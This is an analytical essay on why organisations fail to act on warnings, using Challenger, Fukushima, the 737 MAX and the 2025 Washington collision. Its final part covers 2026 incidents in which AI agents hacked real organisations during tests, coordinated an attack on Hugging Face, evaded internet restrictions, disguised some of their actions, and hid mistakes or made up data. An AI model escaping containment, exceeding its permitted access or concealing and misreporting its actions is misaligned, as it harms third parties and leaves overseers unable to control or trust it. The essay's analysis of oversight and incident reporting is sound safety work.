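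In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive when bad weather might wreck its wheels. Everyone was told how likely the wheels were to fail. Dillon and Tinsley gave some participants an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, and this group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

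People who do not know the odds can rationally take some reassurance from past successes. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be a good one, which fails in 1% of uses, or a bad one, which fails in 20%. Before anyone uses it, the chance of failure is 10.5%. If it does not fail in three uses, the chance falls to about 7.6%, because the machine is now more likely to be a good one. But that is a small change, and if the machine almost failed on one of the three uses, the estimate should probably go up instead. The rover's operators also had figures for the risk, so they had little to learn from earlier luck.

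The effect seems to extend to experts as well as beginners. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied reactions to storms and floods in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

Describing the same kind of event differently can reverse this. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people stories about a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the later danger and took more risks, but they were more willing to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Readers of an accident report could therefore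 respond differently to "a falling tree missed the bedroom by a metre" than to "the house was undamaged".

These were mostly decisions by individuals about invented situations, so they don't show how large the effect is in a company or government agency. On PreventionWeb, Dillon raises the question of what happens in a group if some members have had reassuring near misses and others have had frightening ones. Research on NASA's records gives some evidence about real organisations. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance.

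### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings. The design did not allow for any erosion. Tests showed that a ring with even more damage could still seal the joint, and NASA continued to fly. By January 1986, engineers had found damage in these joints on seven of the 23 flights whose boosters they had recovered. In April 1985, gas had got past the main ring in another joint and damaged the backup. NASA then placed a formal restriction on launches, but a manager waived it before every flight.

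Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to the argument that the O-rings had a safety margin because hot gas had eroded only about a third of the way through them. He compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam, under a load the beam should carry easily. Such a crack would show that the engineers had misunderstood something, not that the bridge had a safety factor of three.

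The safe return of seven shuttle flights with damaged joints was also weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of losing the shuttle, there would be a 48% chance that all seven returned.

The most specific warning came about 15 hours before *Challenger*'s launch on 28 January 1986. The forecast was for temperatures around freezing, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would respond too slowly in the cold. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous launch, when gas had leaked badly past them. Acting on the warning only required waiting for warmer weather.

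NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's engineers could not say exactly how much the cold increased the risk. After a private discussion of about half an hour, Thiokol's managers overruled them and approved the launch. The company normally had to show that its boosters were safe to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove the boosters were unsafe.

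The engineers' case would have been much stronger if their charts had included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged joints, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about one in 250. The engineers could have looked for this pattern at the time, because they had already identified temperature as the problem.

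In 1989 Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used these flights to estimate the risk of launching at 31°F (about −1°C). They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced the estimate to about 2%. Both figures are very uncertain because no earlier shuttle had launched within 22°F of *Challenger*'s temperature, so they depend on the shape of the curve the statisticians chose. Michael Lavine argued in 1991 that other reasonable curves fitted the earlier flights and gave different estimates for cold launches. There was even less evidence about how often a damaged joint would destroy the shuttle.

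Managers could decide whether to delay the launch without an accurate estimate of the risk. NASA's replacement shuttle, *Endeavour*, cost about $1.7 billion, so a delay costing $5 million would have been worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing the shuttle by at least 0.3 percentage points, even without counting the lives of the seven people on board. Continuing to fly in 1981 while engineers ran tests was reasonable. The 1986 launch is much harder to defend, because managers relied on experience from warmer flights and a short delay would have avoided the cold.

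### Fukushima, 2011

The warning before the Fukushima nuclear disaster was a 2002 forecast by a Japanese government panel that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault off the country's north-east coast. The panel put the chance for any particular section of the trench at about 6% over 30 years. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for about 5.7 metres, and the ground around its four oldest reactors was only 10 metres above sea level.

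Staff presented the estimate to a senior manager that June and told him a sea wall could cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast first. Many experts doubted it because historical records showed no such earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre estimate to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011. The tsunami arrived on 11 March, while the society was still working on the question. The water reached about 14 to 15 metres and flooded most of the backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down.

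The disaster came about two years and seven months after the manager's decision, so a wall that took four years would not have been ready. TEPCO might have had time for cheaper measures, such as making the generator rooms watertight or keeping spare batteries and generators on higher ground. The owner of the Tokai nuclear plant, further south, had raised a wall around the plant's cooling pumps after a local government published a new tsunami estimate. Some openings in the wall still needed sealing in March 2011, and one pump flooded, but the others worked and the reactor shut down safely.

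A wall could be worth building even though the forecast was uncertain. Suppose it cost 50 billion yen and would prevent an accident costing 20 trillion yen, slightly less than the government's later estimates of the damage. It would then be worth building if the chance of the tsunami was above 0.25%. The 2002 forecast implied a chance of about 2% over ten years. The wall was therefore a good investment if TEPCO thought the forecast had more than about a one in eight chance of being right, assuming the plant would run for another decade and the wall would work.

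A seawall based on TEPCO's 2008 estimate would probably have let the water in. When Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for damages, it found that the actual tsunami was much larger than the one TEPCO had calculated and came from a different direction. Watertight rooms would have been a better response, since they depend less on predicting where a wave will arrive.

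Courts have also disagreed about the managers' personal responsibility. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident, and a higher court reversed the decision in June 2025. Criminal courts acquitted three executives. TEPCO's decision to seek a second opinion on a disputed forecast before starting a four-year project was defensible. Its decision to do almost nothing in the meantime is harder to defend, because some protection cost far less than a wall.

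TEPCO explained in its own 2012 review that its managers had feared new safety measures would make local residents think the existing plant was unsafe and would help opponents who were suing to close it. An organisation with that worry has a reason to avoid even cheap precautions, because people can see it taking them.

The same company, TEPCO, had acted on a different warning. In 2007 an earthquake damaged its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and temporarily kept staff out of the emergency room. TEPCO responded by building earthquake-proof emergency centres at its plants. The one at Fukushima Daiichi opened in July 2010, and staff used it to manage the disaster eight months later. TEPCO may have found real damage at one of its plants more convincing than a calculation about a tsunami that had never happened at Fukushima Daiichi.

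### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it repeatedly. On 28 October 2018 this happened on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, helped by an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Their written report mentioned some of the faults but not the most important symptoms or what they had done to regain control. Another crew took off in the same aircraft about seven hours later. They could not control it, and all 189 people on board died.

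Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people easily treat a flight like the one from Bali as a success. In this case, though, a more detailed report might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

After the crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise and deal with the fault, and Boeing began work on new software. In early December the FAA projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. According to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the projection assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft until Boeing finished the software, but it considered the instructions to pilots adequate for the time being. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three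 days later, after most other countries had done so.

The FAA needed to know how likely another crash was before the software fix was ready. That depends on how many aircraft are flying, how often each one is likely to crash and how long the repair will take. The agency's figure was alarming, but it was a lifetime total that included decades of flying and a much larger future fleet. It did not show the risk during the repair period, or whether the accidents would come early or late.

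Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet would eventually have 4,800 aircraft and fly for 45 years. The projected 15.4 accidents would then average about one every three years. Only about 315 aircraft were flying, on average, between the two crashes, so if each had the same risk as an aircraft in the full fleet, another crash within 132 days was very unlikely. But the fleet had completed only about 150 aircraft-years of flying before the Lion Air crash, which implies a far higher accident rate.

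| Assumption about the crash rate | Chance of at least one crash in the next 132 days |
|---|---|
| 15.4 accidents spread evenly over 45 years, whatever the size of the fleet | 12% |
| Same total, adjusted for the small number of aircraft flying | 0.8% |
| One crash for every 150 aircraft-years, as in the record so far | About 50% |

The highest figure is probably too high, since the FAA did the calculation only because a crash had just happened, and pilots now knew about MCAS. It is also based on a single accident. The lowest figure depends on pilots nearly always coping. If ten crews in 100 failed to cope instead of one, it would rise to about 8%. The FAA could not have known which figure was right, but all of them cover a period of months and would have been more useful than the lifetime total.

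It was defensible to leave the aircraft in service for the first few days, while investigators established what had happened. But by December the FAA had identified the fault and judged the long-term risk unacceptable. Keeping the aircraft flying safely for months depended on untrained crews responding correctly and quickly while several alarms distracted them. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the tail motor, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel against the force on the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A simulator test with ordinary pilots would have been a better basis for the decision than an assumed success rate.

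### The Washington collision, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an army helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, an established path along the Potomac River that went under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane, and the gap was smaller further from the bank. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its chair, Homendy, analyses it in detail in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

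The warnings went back more than 11 years. After an army helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of local controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years. It also suggested marking danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter charts. The FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground. Members of the group could not recall senior managers explaining why the route stayed where it was.

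Radar data contained a much larger warning. From January 2018 to February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 and a neighbouring route came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The NTSB's monthly averages imply that these counts cover only about 62 of the 86 months, so the true totals may be higher. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) reports more than 15,200 close approaches since 2021, but that count comes from a different system, which includes aircraft within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

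The FAA had the data but did not use it to look for such a pattern. One of its systems flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them individually and classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during those years. Their reviews focused mainly on whether anyone had broken a rule.

Most of these encounters could have happened without anyone breaking a rule. Controllers normally had to keep helicopters and airliners at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. But if a pilot could see the other aircraft, the controller could let the pilot take responsibility for avoiding it, and then no minimum distance applied. Controllers did this routinely because keeping the full distance would have meant holding helicopters back or sending airliners round for another attempt to land.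 So two aircraft could pass within 300 feet of each other while everyone followed the rules. A reviewer who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong, even if such encounters kept happening in the same place.

If an encounter within 500 feet has a one in 350 chance of becoming a collision, four to six encounters a month will lead to a collision every five to seven years on average. One accident in about 350 encounters is far too little evidence for a precise rate, but the calculation shows why a risk that is small on each occasion can be unacceptable for the route. A reviewer who sees only one encounter will reasonably think that the pilots had it under control, because they nearly always do. To see the risk for the route, someone had to add up the encounters and map them. The NTSB did this after the accident and found that the crash site was in one of the places where encounters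 were concentrated.

Others who might have noticed the pattern lacked the data. Homendy reports that the airline had no access to the radar measurements. Many helicopter operators did not know they had triggered collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and the brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near collisions around the airport. The Washington Examiner reports that an investigator said at the NTSB's hearing that FAA managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

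People at the airport had also adjusted to the traffic. When airliners arrived too close together, controllers switched some of them to the other runway, whose approach crossed Route 4. The operations manager described the controllers' attitude as "making it work". This closely resembles what Vaughan found at NASA. Relying on pilots to see each other had worked so often that controllers expected it to work again. On the night of the accident, the helicopter crew said twice that they had the airliner in sight.

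The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, although it had had more than a decade to act before then. The change had a drawback, because police and medical helicopters also needed a way past the airport. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the position of the route, the failure to review it and the failure to act on earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the army's safety system had not detected that helicopters regularly flew above the permitted height.

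### What the organisations did instead

None of these organisations completely ignored its warning. Each relied on something cheaper or less disruptive than the protection available.

| Case | Time from warning to disaster | Protection available | What the organisation relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | About 15 hours from the engineers' recommendation | Wait for warmer weather | Earlier flights that had survived damage |
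| Fukushima | Two years and seven months from the manager's decision | Watertight rooms and spare power, then perhaps a wall | Another study |
| 737 MAX | 132 days from the first crash | Ground the fleet | Instructions to pilots |
| Washington | Over 11 years from the 2013 near miss | Move the helicopter route | Pilots seeing and avoiding each other |

A cheaper measure can be the right choice, but it can also make people feel they have dealt with the problem when they have not. Before accepting one, managers should ask whether it would work if the warning were correct. Another study of flood risk does not protect a generator while the study is under way. Instructions to pilots help only if the pilots can follow them in an emergency. Visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, fails if they are watching the wrong aircraft.

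The burden of proof also fell on the people who wanted to act. Thiokol's engineers could not quantify the danger, TEPCO's staff could not show that the forecast was right, and the controllers in Washington seem never to have learned what evidence would have persuaded the FAA. The managers who made the decisions knew that if they acted they would have to answer for a delay, a large bill or disrupted traffic, while the disaster might never happen.

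All four cases ended in disaster, so they leave out the warnings that organisations acted on. The FAA issues hundreds of orders a year requiring airlines to inspect or repair aircraft, many for faults that have never killed anyone. TEPCO's emergency centre and the wall at Tokai are further examples of organisations acting in time.

Hindsight also makes some of these decisions look worse than they were. TEPCO had real reasons to doubt the tsunami forecast, and the FAA had to judge the 737 MAX after a single crash. The launch of *Challenger* is harder to excuse, because NASA would have lost little by waiting. In Washington, the reviewers who closed each case may have applied the rules correctly, but the FAA had no good reason not to count the encounters. The NTSB has now asked the FAA to define how close is too close and to publish a database of encounters. Once the definition is agreed, the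 FAA could also set the number of encounters at which it must reconsider a route, so that local controllers would not have to persuade it again after every near miss.

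## What the AI incidents of 2026 warned of and what followed

The AI incidents of 2026 are a fairer test of how organisations treat warnings than the four accidents above, whose investigators already knew which disaster they were explaining. Nobody yet knows whether anything worse will follow the AI incidents, so neither the companies nor their critics have much hindsight to rely on.

All six main incidents involved AI *agents*, models that work through a task on a computer by themselves, often for hours. Each time, agents reached systems their developer had not meant them to reach. Four of the incidents happened while companies were testing what their models could do.

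### Six incidents and when the public heard

The earliest intrusions began in April, during Anthropic's tests of its models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional companies on a network that was meant to be closed. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, the network had a live internet connection. In six test runs, models got into the systems of three real organisations instead. The worst intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

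In a very similar case in May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies while Irregular was testing it. Gemini also had internet access that nobody had intended.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi* reports that the agent reached non-public files, though the government has found no sign that it obtained anyone's health records.

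The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while trying to pass a hacking test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

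In the following weeks, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing. The last of the six came on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer recognised it | Public disclosure | Days from event to disclosure |
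|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | 110 to 140 |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | 98 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 from the start of the attack |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | August | Unknown |
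| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | 5 at most |

The Australian government itself heard from OpenAI on 10 September, after 84 days.

The table can't show that companies have become faster at disclosing incidents, even though the delays in it fall from more than three months in the spring to five days in September. The list was compiled in September, so it could include an incident from 20 September only if somebody disclosed it within days. If another agent broke in somewhere on 21 September and the news takes 100 days to come out, the public will hear about it on 30 December.

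The table is also far from complete. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents during testing in at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has examined the claim. If it is right, the table contains fewer than one in 25 of OpenAI's incidents.

### Time to notice and time to tell

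A long delay can mean that a developer did not notice an incident or that it noticed and kept quiet. At Anthropic, nearly all of the delay came from not noticing. Its staff started looking on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the six intrusions. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them, and a 50% chance would have required a sample of about 15,000. Occasional spot checks are therefore almost useless for finding events this rare. Anthropic says that monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner, and it now plans to monitor them continuously.

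Google's delay was largely in disclosing what it already knew. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company learned of the intrusions at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that by then Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

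Google had some grounds for its decision. It said that Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases and had done no harm, and the three companies had been told. But governments spent August deciding how seriously to take these incidents without knowing about one at another large developer.

The owners of the hacked systems were generally no quicker. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed the breach of its health portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He called it unacceptable that OpenAI had sent its notice to a general email address at the agency that runs the portal. Two more weeks passed before the public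 heard, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

Hugging Face was the exception, disclosing the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

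### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message from one agent to others to 12 May. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet from a supposedly closed test environment. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission.

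On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents sharing messages during a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down that day, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. A day later, agents were online and exchanging messages again.

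The attack on Hugging Face began 46 days after the events of 26 May, 14 days after the June alert and six days after the shutdown. Stopping the tests would have taken hours, so OpenAI had time. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The failure resembles the one before Three Mile Island, when a warning reached the company but not the people who could use it. The leaders who handled the July shutdown did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Staff may also have mistaken an alert about suspicious activity for part of the test, since agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack.

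But stopping the tests would not have solved the whole problem. The July repairs closed some openings, and the agents found others within a day. OpenAI later discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits when their proper tools failed. Changing that behaviour takes much longer than repairing a server. The May observation would probably have given OpenAI enough time to start changing it, but the July alert would not.

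One possible warning sign could have been found without monitoring the agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Testers could have removed the impossible tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to give up. But they learned how much these tasks mattered only by studying the incident, so the finding is more useful for designing future tests than for assigning blame for this one.

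Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the short period they could examine. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did in July, though the exact figures are less certain. The findings can't show whether OpenAI should have acted in May or June, and the public has only the company's own account to go on for that question.

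They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. A developer that relies on such transcripts for early warning therefore can't assume they are always accurate.

OpenAI staff had raised broader security concerns well before 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, based on Reuters reporting, cites five people who said employees' warnings had reached executives and the board. One concern was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems and regularly checks its tools.

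### Whether sharing would have warned the next developer

The best evidence that sharing information about incidents works comes from late July. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular says the affected developers heard about the problem in late July and that it has fixed the known faults on its side. In about ten days, one announcement therefore exposed intrusions that had gone unnoticed at two other companies for two or three months.

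Anthropic's and Google's incidents both involved the testing firm Irregular and the same unintended internet access, and in both Irregular had invented a target with the same name as a real company. If Anthropic had noticed its first intrusion promptly and told Irregular, the firm could probably have fixed the fault before some or all of Google's tests in May, which might have prevented Google's incident. The two flights that misread the approach to Dulles Airport in 1974 were a similar case.

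But Anthropic had nothing to share in April, because nobody there had noticed. A rule requiring developers to share incidents within a day would have made no difference unless developers had also looked for them.

By late May, OpenAI could have announced that its agents had been leaving each other messages. Anthropic found its own cases three days after OpenAI's July announcement of a break-in at a well-known company, so an announcement on 26 May might have led Anthropic to them eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic would probably not have reacted as strongly to news of the messages, since the break-in got attention partly because it had a victim.

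An earlier warning from Anthropic would also have helped OpenAI less than it helped Google. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was already open, while OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to stop them. Checking for open connections would have been the right response to the first problem but far from enough for the second. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

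The companies drew different conclusions about their models. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's aims, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. Its oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, a newer one convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. The improvement from oldest to newest is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and treats it as a failure of both security and training.

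Existing reporting laws do little to get warnings from one developer to another. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents that put nobody in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either in these cases. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Even if it does, the report would go to the state's emergency services office, and the law does not require developers to tell their competitors.

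Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Wijk and his co-authors admit they knew while writing that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigations to be compulsory above a set level of severity, with access like that of the NTSB, which investigated the Washington collision. Investigators would then not have to worry about whether companies would invite them back.

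### Pauses, promises and legal duties

The quickest responses were pauses. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and, according to *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. One source told Reuters that in August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work.

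After the 20 September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was probably a bigger sacrifice than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a product launch.

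On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes these as less dramatic cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Reporting such minor cases is a good sign.

Four days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

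The United States had announced an arrangement with China a few days before, on 25 September. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel lets governments warn each other but does not oblige them to.

In November the promise about evaluators became more concrete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of this kind. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. This work is much broader than METR's six-day visit in the summer. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance,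 and that OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

State officials used legal powers they already had. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California's did the same in September. On 16 November California sued, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, so the case could eventually make some of the company's promises legally binding.

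| Measure | Type | Who decides whether it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Temporary | The company |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Temporary, with no end date | OpenAI |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Voluntary | OpenAI and the evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies that signed |
| US–China incident channel | Voluntary | The two governments |
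| Subpoenas from Alabama and California | Binding | State officials and courts |
| Orders sought in California's lawsuit | Binding if granted | The court |
| Reporting laws in California and New York | Binding, but older than the incidents | State legislatures |

None of the binding measures is a law passed in response to the incidents. New York legislators approved the state's reporting requirement, which is not yet in force, before the attack on Hugging Face.

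### Why some proposals advanced

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy, and found that governments seldom start with a problem and then work out the best solution. Specialists develop proposals for years, often before politicians care about the subject. Problems come to public attention for other reasons, such as an accident. Meanwhile, elections, public opinion and interest groups change what politicians are willing to do.

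Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a moment he called a *policy window*. The window usually closes quickly, because public attention moves on or the people in power change, so those who already have a proposal have an advantage.

The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 fits this account well. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. They could agree on it within five months partly because the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

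The Hugging Face attack also made a problem hard to deny. It had a clear victim, and OpenAI's admission settled whether AI was involved, which might remain uncertain in a pandemic. The proposals that advanced didn't require new legislation. METR and other groups already had staff who knew how to examine models, so a company could invite them in, and state attorneys general could use existing laws against unfair business practices.

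Compulsory investigations would have addressed a recognised problem, but they lacked a ready proposal and political will. After the attack, METR called for independent inquiries into root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. This is a good start on a proposal, but it came after the attack and does not specify which agency would compel a company to cooperate. Political will was missing in Washington. On the day the companies signed the accord, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, a position that allowed little more than a voluntary agreement.

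Having a proposal ready was not enough either. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presented a five-level severity scale for losses of control, meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. The attack is hard to place on this scale because OpenAI regained control, which suggests level 3, but the agents had disguised some of their actions and done real damage, which are signs of level 4. A government that wanted to use the scale would first have to settle such cases and decide what to do at each level. Companies have the same difficulty with their capability thresholds.

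Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because one can always say that a successful proposal was ready and that a failed one lacked political will. The three elements also affect each other, since a bad enough accident can change what politicians are willing to do. Still, the account implies that people who want compulsory investigations should draft the law now, including which agency would act and how severe an incident would have to be, because a worse incident might create the political will but would leave little time for drafting.

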